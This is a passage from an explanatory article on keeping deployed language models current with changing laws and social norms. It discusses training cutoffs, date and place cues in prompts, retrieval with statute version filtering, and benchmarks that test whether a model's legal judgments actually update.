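# Keeping deployed language models current with changing legal and social norms

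## What goes out of date in a deployed model, and what would count as updating it?

A large language model writes text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, which is full of norms. A norm is a legal or social rule or standard by which people judge whether conduct is acceptable, such as a notice period in a tenancy statute, a doctrine that a court has laid down, or the expectation that dinner guests do not film each other. When people ask a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit or whether a manager's email was out of line, the answer depends on what the collection contained when the developer assembled it. Legislatures, courts and communities keep changing norms after that date, so a model that stays in service long enough will end up applying norms that no longer hold.

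Some norms are specific enough to leave little room for argument, such as a rule that a tenant gets three months' notice. Applying an open-textured standard, such as reasonableness or good faith, takes judgment, and that judgment can change while the wording stays the same. A developer can give a model the new text when a notice rule changes, but there is often no new text to give when views of what is reasonable change.

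In an invented example, a payroll clerk asks to work from home three days a week, and her employer refuses without ever giving a reason. She could live in either of two invented countries, Arden or Belmar. In Arden, a statute let employers refuse such requests without explanation until an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers must now give a written business reason within 30 days, or the request counts as granted. Belmar has no statute on home working, but its labour code has required employers since 1985 to treat staff requests "reasonably". Belmar's highest court held in 2008 that wanting people on the premises was a good enough reason to refuse, then overruled that decision in 2024. In 2019 most people in Belmar saw home working as a favour, but by 2026 most saw a flat refusal as high-handed.

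| Invented case | Refusal in March 2019 | Refusal in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arden (statute) | Lawful; no reason needed | Unlawful; the request counts as granted |
| Belmar (reasonableness) | Reasonable under the 2008 ruling | Probably unreasonable |

### How a model comes to hold a norm

Most of what a model learns about employers' duties comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text such as statutes, judgments, textbooks, news and complaints about bosses on web forums. The patterns in that text end up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, without an engineer entering any rules. Models learn even loosely defined legal standards, such as reasonableness, this way. In nearly 10,000 simulated judgments, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that language models reproduced how lay people apply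 reasonableness, including in ways that contradict legal treatises. In negligence, for instance, the models gave more weight to whether conduct matched what others do than to whether it was economically efficient.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more like the ones they chose. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) also describes constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a short list of written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's principles for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce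 synthetic data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent. Both documents concern how the model itself should behave, so the model's answers about what an employer owes a payroll clerk presumably still come mostly from the training text and the example answers.

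The example answers may matter more than their small volume suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took on 550 contested questions during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set the stances, often early. When they trained one model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely moved towards neutrality and became more supportive of immigration. Preference training on a standard dataset then changed little, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. WildChat's neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the older model that wrote the answers in those conversations.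 So a developer who refreshes the pretraining text but reuses old example answers may carry an old model's stances forward. This evidence comes from small models and political topics, however, and may not apply to labour law in a commercial system.

### What the cutoff fixes, and what the prompt can add

A model's training data contains little or no text from after its training cutoff, a date that developers usually state. *norregel*, a benchmark of dated figures in Norwegian law (Nicolaysen, 2026), lists cutoffs of 31 January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that most providers don't change the weights of a released version, so the information in them stays the same until the provider withdraws that version.

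A model's stated cutoff date is only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a case of knowledge reaching a few months past it, but reliable knowledge probably stops short of it more often. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, *LLMLagBench* (2025) measured reliable knowledge only up to September 2023, against a declared cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. If a norm changed shortly before the cutoff, there was little time for commentary on the new norm to appear, while decades of judgments and textbooks may reflect the old one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that three chatbots tended to reproduce superseded reasoning about a 2018 reform of Indian contract remedies long after it had passed, and the volume of older text is a plausible reason for this too. A model may therefore fail to apply a change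 that came before its cutoff.

The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions and any documents that software has inserted. A prompt can contain Arden's amendment even if the training text does not. Learning from the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes it from fine-tuning on that basis. A trained-in norm is one the model applies from its weights when the prompt supplies none. A supplied norm is one that a user, a developer or a search system has put in the prompt, so removing that text removes the norm.

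### Amendment, overruling and drift

An amended statute is the easiest change to track, because it has a date and a new text. Such amendments are also very common. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 55% of the 1,031 Acts Thailand's parliament has passed since 2002 amended or repealed an earlier one. It also checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half of them, and two thirds of those from the Supreme Court, cite law that has changed since the decision. An amendment can make an old answer wrong only if it changes the rule and not just the wording. Of the amended items in the paper's benchmark, 428 involve a changed rule and 331 only a rewording. Some legal changes are not labelled as amendments. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) built a test from seven relations that the EU's official law database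 records between legal acts, including "implicitly repeals" and "rendered obsolete by". Someone who read only the older act would not notice that either of these applied.

Courts can change a norm without changing the statute. When Belmar's court overruled its 2008 decision, the word "reasonably" stayed in the labour code and the 2008 judgment stayed in the archives. A model trained on those archives has been exposed to that judgment and perhaps a hundred later cases that applied it. Models have trouble recognising an overruling even when they are given the documents. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) reports that, in an open-ended identification task, every model tested did worse on older cases than on modern ones. Reinterpretation is even harder to identify, because a court may narrow a precedent over several judgments without ever declaring it overruled,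 and lawyers can disagree for years about whether the norm has changed.

Community standards often change without any formal enactment. Stańczak and colleagues describe social norms as equilibria that people keep renegotiating. They give the example of working from home, which many employers once thought unprofessional and many industries now accept, and say that a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text could reinforce the older view. *Hatevolution* (2025) reports a similar problem with hate speech, where language changes fast enough to make fixed test sets unreliable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* uses the term "democratic lag" for the legal version of the problem, in which a model reflects past majorities even though a standard such as reasonableness is supposed to follow present ones.

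Amendment, overruling and drift leave very different evidence. A researcher can take an answer key from a dated statute, and often from a court ruling, but nobody publishes the date on which a flat refusal became unreasonable. Evidence about updating is therefore strongest for statutes and limited for open-textured standards, where what people now think may itself be in dispute.

### Why the newest norm can be the wrong one

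Courts often judge conduct by the norm in force when it occurred, so the as-of date, meaning the date whose norms govern the case, need not be today. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives two German examples that support opposite conclusions.

Staleness is the error of applying a superseded norm to facts that a newer one governs. For example, the German Civil Code required tenants to object to an eviction notice by signed letter until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient. If a tenant objects by email in February 2025, a model that still applies the old rule will wrongly treat the objection as invalid. A recency error is the reverse, applying today's norm to facts that an older one governs. Suppose that in March 2017 a police officer ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge, who was on duty and available. The order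 was unlawful at the time, but an amendment of August 2017 lets the police give such orders themselves, so a model that applies the current text will wrongly treat the order as lawful.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe a recency error in a Thai social security case. A woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings. The legislature added siblings in 2015. A model answered that the sister was entitled to the money when given the 2015 text, but its answer matched the court's when given the older text.

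Choosing the as-of date can itself require legal judgment. Akarajaradwong and colleagues grade against the law in force on the day of the decision, while Prior and colleagues use the law in force on the day the facts occurred. The two can differ if the law was amended in between. Legal systems also differ over whether an overruling applies to earlier conduct. The applicable law depends on place as well, since Arden's 30-day rule has no force in Belmar.

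An update should therefore add the new norm without erasing the old one. Ukrainian case law is a large-scale example. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) reports a drop of 27.9 percentage points when a system trained on pre-war cases was tested on cases from the full-scale invasion, and a smaller drop when the training and test periods were reversed. The paper's explanation is that wartime courts kept applying the older statutes alongside the new ones.

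### The methods in brief

- Stating a date or a place in the prompt tells the model which norms to apply and relies on its weights to contain them.
- Retrieval searches a collection of documents, such as statutes, court decisions or opinion surveys, and places the results in the prompt before the model answers.
- Model editing makes a targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one association and leave the rest alone.
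- Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on chosen examples or documents, which a developer may generate specially so that they all presuppose the new norm.
- Continual learning updates the weights in steps as new data arrives, while trying to keep what the model had learned before.
- Periodic retraining replaces the model with one that the developer has trained on a fresher collection.

Researchers have developed model editing and continual learning mainly for facts. Stańczak and colleagues call their use for changing social norms underexplored.

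### When a correct statement leaves the judgment where it was

Suppose a developer puts Arden's amendment in the prompt and a user asks for the rule on home-working requests. The model might answer, correctly, that an employer must give a written business reason within 30 days. If the user then describes the clerk's case of March 2026, the model might still reply that employers are generally free to organise work as they see fit, that the clerk has no right to work from home, and that the refusal stands. The model can state the rule by repeating a sentence in the prompt, but to decide the case it also draws on its training text about employers, requests and refusals, nearly all of which predates the amendment.

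The clearest measurement of such a split concerns the current year, which is much simpler than a norm. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked models what year it was, and also gave them openings such as "In 2024 there" to see whether the next word was "was" or "will". Telling the model a different year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by the verb tenses in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on year-shifted text brought the tenses to the target year in only one of eight models, and weight edits tailored to the tenses left the stated year almost unchanged. A verb tense is not a legal judgment, so these figures don't measure how often the clerk would lose her case. They do show that a model can encode the same information in two places, and that a method can change one without changing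 the other.

Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found that models can know about a change without applying it in ordinary question answering. Vietnam merged most of its provinces in July 2025, and at least 20 of the 67 models they tested knew about the reform. But when asked plain, undated questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier benchmark, LawShift, models fell back on outdated legal concepts after statutes had changed.

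When a model states the new norm correctly, its judgment has changed only if the shift carries over to new cases. Otherwise, it has given a surface answer. Most legal benchmarks cannot distinguish the two because, according to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), they take the governing rule as given and grade only its application.

### Five tests for a changed judgment

An update counts as a changed judgment if it passes five tests: it holds up under paraphrase, extends to unseen cases, carries through to downstream consequences, withstands challenge by the user, and doesn't affect unrelated cases. The tests apply whether the norm is in the weights or in the prompt, but a norm in the prompt has to pass them only while the text is there. Suppose again that a developer has updated a model with Arden's amendment.

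The paraphrase test comes first because it is the least demanding. The developer's material contained the phrase "a refusal without written business reasons". A user might write: "Arden, March 2026. My boss said no to remote days and won't tell me why. Can he do that?" If the answer changes with the wording, the model has learned only the developer's phrase.

Unseen cases test whether a model can apply the norm to new facts. For example, a warehouse supervisor in Arden applies in April 2026 to draw up the rosters from home on Fridays, and the employer refuses but sends its written reason only on day 40. The model should conclude that the refusal is invalid because the reason came too late, even though no training example mentioned rosters or day 40. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark on environmental enforcement, includes a good way to test this. The model judges the same facts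 twice, under the original provision and under an altered one, and its conclusion should change only if the alteration calls for it.

A model's success on paraphrases of its training questions is a limited guide to how it will handle unseen cases. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers in which one demographic group's opinions outnumbered another's, using 25 rewordings of each question. On the original wording of those questions, the models leaned towards the larger group even more than the training mix did. On questions not covered in training, they leaned the same way but less, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied about 70% of the examples.

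Questions about downstream consequences test whether a model applies the norm to the conclusions that depend on it. Suppose the employer dismisses the clerk for staying away from the office on the three days she had asked for. Under the amendment her request counts as granted, so she was not absent without leave, but a model could recite the 30-day rule and still conclude that she was. Phan and Nguyen note that benchmarks for model editing already test whether an inserted fact spreads to the facts it entails. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) similarly tests prompts that tell a model to ignore everything after a given date, using one set of questions for direct facts and another for events causally linked to later knowledge.

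In the challenge test, the user disputes the model's answer: "I've practised employment law here for twenty years and no employer has ever had to give reasons. Are you sure?" The model should stand by the amendment. It should also yield to a good objection, such as that the refusal dates from 2019, so that it can't pass just by refusing to change its answer. Molfetta and colleagues ran a similar test by altering dates, scope and legal relations in the documents they supplied, though no user argued with the models. The models tended to trust the falsified documents too much, and the larger models did so more. Liu and colleagues found that preferences reversed by later training flipped more easily under intervention, and an updated norm is a preference of this kind. Researchers who write new claims into a model's weights apply similar pressure to test how firmly the model holds those claims.

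The remaining test is whether the update has damaged answers that should not have changed. The same refusal is still lawful in Arden in March 2019, and Belmar's employer has no 30-day deadline to answer in 2026 because Belmar has no such rule. The amendment does not cover unpaid leave, so the answer to whether an employer in Arden may refuse it without giving reasons should be the same as before. A model that now applies the written-reasons requirement everywhere has replaced its outdated answers with recency errors and a few other mistakes. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) addresses this by pairing changes that should alter a legal prediction with changes that should not.

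An evaluator can also give a model all five tests about Belmar, but grading them is harder. Arden's statute settles whether day 40 is too late. For Belmar, the evaluator would have to compare the model's verdicts on many refusals with those of recent courts or of people in Belmar today, and check that its verdicts for 2026, but not for 2019, had shifted by about as much as theirs. Where the courts and the public disagree, the evaluator must first decide whose standard the model should follow.

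## Does stating a date or a place in the prompt change the norm a model applies?

A developer can easily add a line such as "Today is 7 October 2026" or "The user lives in Germany" to every prompt. The line changes which learned patterns the model draws on, because its training text continued differently after "in 2010" than after "in 2024", and after "in Germany" than after "in California". The model may then apply a different norm, but only one it learned in training, so a date or place alone doesn't help with norms that appeared after the training text ended.

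Suppose a model has a training cutoff of June 2025. If Arden's legislature passed its amendment in February 2025, the training text may include the new 30-day rule and its start date of 1 January 2026, and stating "March 2026" in the prompt could lead the model to apply the rule. If the legislature passed the amendment in November 2025, the training text does not include the rule, and no date in the prompt will lead the model to apply it.

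People put dates and places in prompts to control which norm a model applies, and places work considerably better than dates. Telling the model today's date should make it use the latest norm it has learned. Asking it to judge as of a past date should make it use an older norm, as judging the clerk's refusal of March 2019 requires. Naming a country or state should make it use the norm of that place.

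### Today's date

Unless the prompt contains a date, a model has to infer the current date from its training text, which has little coverage of the most recent months. Van Adrichem and colleagues test this by giving a model a month and a weekday and asking for the year. But as their results on verb tense showed, the year a model states can differ from the year its other output implies. Another way to find a model's default date is to ask questions whose answers change from year to year and check which year its answers match.

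In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 20,148 questions about facts that change often. The questions were built from Wikipedia tables, and each has at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched those for 2019 best. Its largest version scored only 17.2 out of 100 against the 2022 answers on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

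They then tried to get the model to give answers current to 2022. Prompting raised the score to 27.4 when they ended each question with "as of year 2022, the answer is" and put five example questions with 2022 answers before it. Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, with no dates in the prompt, raised it to 27.9. The gap was wider when the target was 2021, with fine-tuning at 29.2 and prompting at 25.9. Fine-tuning also worked for 2010, where the tuned model scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the untuned one.

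Fine-tuning seems to have brought out knowledge that Llama 2 already had. The most useful training questions were those it could already sometimes answer correctly, and training on answers from random years did not make its answers more recent. Still, the model tuned to 2022 scored 55.4 when answers correct for any year since 2000 counted, about twice its score for 2022 alone, so many of its answers were right only for some other year.

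Stating a date in the prompt can bring out recent knowledge without any example questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a model that, when told its knowledge ended in November 2023, produced information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on the 15th of that month. This is only one anecdote, however, and both that paper and *Set the Clock* concern facts. Later studies of social attitudes found that stating a year has much less effect.

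### What ChronoCulture found about dated attitudes

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) used 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme that were asked repeatedly in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They paired an older and a newer survey year for the same question in the same country, which gave 10,360 pairs. They asked six models to estimate what percentage of people had chosen each answer in each year. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V3.

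To compare two sets of percentages, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many people would have to change their answer and how far along the scale they would have to move. For a question with K evenly spaced options, the formula is

W = (sum of |F₁(j) − F₂(j)| for j = 1 to K − 1) ÷ (K − 1),

where F₁(j) and F₂(j) are the shares of people in the two sets who chose option j or a lower one. W is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other.

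One question, put to people in Bangladesh, was whether army rule is a good way to govern. In 1996, 1.0% called it very good, 5.8% fairly good, 23.1% fairly bad and 70.1% very bad. In 2018 the shares were 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9%. The cumulative shares differ by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points, which average 25.2, so W is about 0.25. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a test based only on the most common answer would have shown no change. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which attitudes shifted.

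Saha and colleagues sorted the pairs by how far opinion had actually moved. They called a pair stable if W was at most 0.03, about what survey sampling alone would produce. To avoid penalising a model for not knowing a country at all, they kept only the 75% of question-country combinations on which the model's undated estimate came closest to some survey year. The table gives the range across the six models.

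| | Stable (W up to 0.03) | Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | Very strong (0.20 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years estimated to within 0.10 | 54–80% | 44–66% | 23–37% | 10–20% |
| The same, using one undated estimate for both years | 64–88% | 48–68% | 16–25% | 0% |
| Identical estimates for the two years | – | 16–56% | 12–46% | 10–33% |
| Median share of the real change captured, where the estimates differ | – | 0.60–0.95 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.26–0.40 |
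| Median match in direction, where the estimates differ (1 = same direction) | – | 0.21–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

The models usually gave similar estimates for the two years. For example, attitudes to abortion in Canada shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B gave similar estimates for both years. In 80–87% of the pairs where opinion had moved, both estimates were closer to the same year's survey, and in only 9–15% was each estimate closest to the survey from its own year. When opinion had moved a lot and a model's estimates differed at all, the difference was usually in the right direction but well under half the size of the change in the surveys.

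Adding the year to a question also brought little benefit, improving 20–44% of estimates and worsening a similar share. The exception was in pairs where opinion had shifted very strongly. There, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 in every model, a small gain compared with the shift of at least 0.20. Naming the newer year hardly helped at any size of shift, which suggests that adding "it is 2026" to a prompt may do little to update a model's estimate of what people accept.

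Accuracy varied a lot by topic. For large shifts in attitudes to family life, the models' estimates moved in the right direction 94% of the time. For democracy, social inequality and work, they did so only about half the time and were often the same for both years. Of these topics, work is closest to the question of whether Belmar's employer was reasonable. On stable questions in the World Values Survey, the models were about as accurate for the Middle East and North Africa as for Western countries. But for large shifts, they estimated both years correctly in only 16% of pairs for the Middle East and North Africa, compared with 35% for Western countries.

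Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, reached similar conclusions with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They combined ten World Values Survey indicators into a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models captured 45–68% of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.6 Flash consistently did better than chance at placing changes in the right period.

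Both studies also asked models about countries without naming a year. Daryani and colleagues found that the survey closest to a model's answer was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest one. This is limited evidence of a fixed, outdated default, because the surveys come in waves several years apart. Claude had the longest lag, at 0.97 waves, and a wave picked at random would be a little over one wave behind. In the same comparison, Saha and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's undated estimates matched the newest survey only slightly more often than a random choice would. Undated answers about attitudes may therefore mix several periods instead of describing a single year.

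### Why facts respond to a date more than attitudes do

Part of the explanation is probably how training text records dates. A Wikipedia table lists the year next to each fact, whereas people who complain about a boss online seldom mention the year, and a forum post from 2012 may read much like one from 2022. The experiments also used different prompts and models. Zhao and colleagues added five examples from the target year and used a Llama 2 model without post-training. The attitude studies gave only the year to post-trained assistants, and post-training may make a model less responsive to such cues.

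If this explanation is right, a date should help more with amended statutes than with open-textured standards, because the date an amendment takes effect usually appears in the legal text. None of these studies tested that. Their prompts also name whole years, while a statute changes on a particular day. The German rule on blood samples changed in August 2017, so "in 2017" does not settle which version applies.

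### Asking a model to forget

Some researchers use much stronger wording than a year alone. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes an instruction telling the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it learned nothing later. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* uses a similar instruction that also forbids reasoning about later trends. Its 689 counterfactual questions avoid specific dates and events so that the wording doesn't reveal the later knowledge the model is supposed to ignore.

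This kind of instruction suits a researcher who wants to test forecasts on events that have already happened. It suits legal questions less well, because a court judging old conduct doesn't ignore everything that has happened since. If Belmar applies its 2024 overruling to earlier conduct, a judge hearing the March 2019 case today has to use it, and a model told that its memory ends in 2018 would miss it. The model has to consider the later change and decide whether it applies retroactively. A better prompt would therefore include the date of the facts, the date of the decision, and the question of which law governs.

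### Naming a country or state

Daryani and colleagues also measured the effect of naming a country in the prompt. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position on the map. Naming the country cut that distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, a large improvement given that the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. Adding the year of the latest survey barely changed the average error, which went from 0.153 to 0.151 for Gemini and from 0.177 to 0.182 for Claude. This is a slightly unfair test of adding a date, because a question in the present tense already implies roughly the same period. The models still placed some countries badly, above all Thailand, with an average error of 0.40.

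Law allows a more direct test, because the same facts can lead to different results in different places. If a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents 385 sets of facts that give no hint of a legal system, with the result of each under the law of China, California and Germany. When the question named one of the three, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max chose the right conclusion 98–100% of the time. They were much worse at citing the law behind it, with overlap scores of 46 to 61 out of 100.

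So the place changed the outcome, and the citations were the weaker part. A model that had adjusted only its citations and tone would have shown the opposite pattern. *Place Matters* (2025) can't separate these two cases, because it puts Los Angeles, London or Sydney into the same legal queries but grades only the law the model cites, not its answer.

The near-perfect scores in *CrossLex* probably overstate how well naming a place works in practice. The questions are multiple choice, and Yang and colleagues kept an item only if three other language models had agreed on the answer and cited suitable law, which removed many cases that models find hard. Legally trained reviewers then checked the remaining items. The results for small models also show that naming a place helps only if the model has learned the law that applies there. Qwen3-8B was right 95% of the time on Chinese law but only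 57% on German law.

The models had more trouble when they had to assign conclusions from a shared list to all three places at once. Claude got every place right in 87% of items, Qwen in 72%, GPT-5.6 in 44% and Gemini in 41%. Yang and colleagues conclude that models lose track of which rule belongs to which legal system. Trouble with the answer format could also partly explain the results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini. Their scores for each single place were barely higher than their scores for all three together, so they tended to get whole items wrong. A model that had only swapped two places would still have got the third right. A user who needs to compare countries may do better to ask about each one separately.

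If the user names no place, a model may assume one from the language of the question. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as legal protections against discrimination, in English and in Chinese. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of their responses to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their responses to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, many responses stayed general or compared several countries, but language still had an effect in the same direction in all seven models, whether their developers were American or Chinese. A clerk in Arden who writes in Chinese could therefore get an answer based on Chinese labour law. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location or state which country's rules it has assumed.

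### What a stated date is still good for

Naming a place does well on one of the five tests for a changed judgment, because leading models reach different results on new facts when the jurisdiction changes. Stating a year does badly on the test for unrelated answers. The models in *ChronoCulture* gave noticeably different estimates for the two years in 30–36% of the pairs where opinion had not changed. The table shows that one undated estimate was more accurate on those pairs than two dated ones. The closest evidence on downstream consequences is the verb-tense experiment, which is also discouraging. None of these studies had a user dispute the answer.

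A date is still worth including, because it adds only a few words to the prompt and some tasks depend on it. If the model has Arden's amendment, from its weights or from the prompt, it needs the date of the refusal to decide whether the old or the new rule applies, and it needs dates to work out that a reason sent on day 40 came too late. Stating an older year can help when a norm has changed a great deal, as it did for the very strong shifts in *ChronoCulture*. Today's date also allows a model to work out that its training ended months ago and to warn the user that the law may have changed, but the model can't state the new law without the text. A retrieval system can use the as-of date to pick the version that was in force.

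## Does retrieval make a model apply the statute in force on the right date?

A retrieval system can give a model Arden's amendment even if the model's training text never contained it. But the system has to find the right section and choose the version that governs the clerk's case, and the model has to use that text. Two benchmarks from 2026, one German and one French, tested this on real statutes. Most models reached far more correct outcomes when the prompt contained the right version. But in the German test, even the best results had fully correct reasoning only about half the time.

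### From the question to the answer

The developer first builds an index. Software cuts the statutes into pieces, and an embedding model turns each piece into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When the clerk asks whether her employer can refuse home working without a reason, the system computes an embedding for her question too.

The software then ranks the pieces by how close their embeddings are to the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Many systems also rank the pieces by the words they share with the question and merge the two rankings. The software copies the top few pieces of statutory text into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

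### Why similar wording is a poor guide to amended law

After Arden's amendment, the index may hold two versions of the same section, with the same number and nearly the same words. The clerk's question is about equally close to both, so a similarity score is little help in choosing between them. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which sets the standard corporate tax rate. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, and little else in the wording needs to change from one version to the next.

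Some changes in German law are even smaller. A 2024 act, published in Germany's federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), replaced the word for "in writing" with the words for "in text form" in sections of the Commercial Code.

Some systems have a language model reorder the search results, which can make the problem worse. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. Passages given more recent dates moved up the ranking.

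If a developer indexes only the current law, every question about the past will bring up today's text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. An amendment added housing to the list of social rights in 2000, so a model that reads the current list will probably wrongly answer yes. If the developer instead indexes a complete copy of the code after every amendment, near-identical copies of one article can fill the top search results and crowd out other provisions the model needs. Storing the original statute and its amendments separately would leave the model to reconstruct the old text itself, because an amending act usually contains only the replacement words.

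### Filtering by date

To avoid the problem, version filtering records in the index when each version of a statute took effect and when it stopped applying. The system then takes the relevant date from the question and discards every version that was not valid on that date.

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, built such a system for 16 major Chinese statutes. A language model extracts dates, article numbers and legal terms from the question, and the software removes the versions that were not in force. It then ranks the remaining pieces by exact keywords, by embeddings and by BM25, a standard word-matching formula. The merged score of a piece is

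score = 3 ÷ (60 + k) + 2 ÷ (60 + e) + 1 ÷ (60 + b),

where k, e and b are its places in the keyword, embedding and BM25 rankings. Suppose the software had skipped the filter and both versions of Arden's section were still in the index. If the new version came first in all three rankings and the old one second, their scores would be 6 ÷ 61 = 0.098 and 6 ÷ 62 = 0.097. A trivial difference in wording could reverse that order, even for a question about 2019.

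The filter changed the outcome in one case, an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 over whether an audio-recorded will could override a notarised one. It could not under the Inheritance Law then in force, but the Civil Code of 2021 changed the priority of notarised wills. The filtered system retrieved the old law and answered correctly, while the systems without a filter applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite conclusion.

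Across the whole benchmark, the evidence that the system of Fan and colleagues judges cases better is weaker than the evidence that it recites the law better. When asked for the text of an article as it stood in a given year, the system scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official wording, while the best competitor, DeepSeek-V3.2 without retrieval, scored 63.3. But on multiple-choice questions about legal cases, the system was right only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for DeepSeek. This comparison doesn't cleanly test whether a model applies the law in force on a given date, because DeepSeek is a much larger model and only 16 of the 128 case questions mention a year. Still, the system clearly did not judge cases well, even though it could produce the right text.

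The system also had to learn to include dates in its searches. Fan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and it used dates in its queries more and more often. On the two test sets, it wrote 502 and 537 queries with a date, while other search agents built on the same base model wrote between 97 and 227. A model with a search tool may therefore leave the date out of its search even when the user gives one.

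### The tenancy example, step by step

A filter helps in the case of the German tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email, but it is not enough on its own. According to Haufe, a German legal publisher, section 574b of the Civil Code no longer requires written form and has allowed objections in text form, such as an email, since 1 January 2025.

Prior and colleagues use a question in which a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025 and the tenant objects by email on 20 February. A filtering system looks for the statute in force in February 2025, so it discards the version that expired in December and gives the model the new one, under which the objection is valid. If both events had happened two months earlier, the system would have supplied the old version, under which the objection is invalid.

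Choosing the date is harder if the landlord gives notice on 10 December 2024 and the tenant objects by email on 20 January 2025. The benchmark's reference answer uses the version in force when the tenant objected, so the system should filter by the January date. A system that took the first date in the question would retrieve the superseded rule. Many real users would give no date, so the system would have to ask for one or assume the events are recent.

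Sometimes the version in force on the right date is not the one that governs. The Deutscher Mieterbund (2025), the German tenants' association, explains that the act that changed section 574b also relaxed the form requirement for long-term commercial leases. That change also took effect on 1 January 2025, but Arnold (2024), in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete*, notes that the new rule applies in full to existing leases only from 2 January 2026. For a dispute in June 2025 about an older lease, a date filter would supply the new text without this limit, so the system would also have to retrieve the transitional provision, which is in a separate statute.

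### What the German benchmark found

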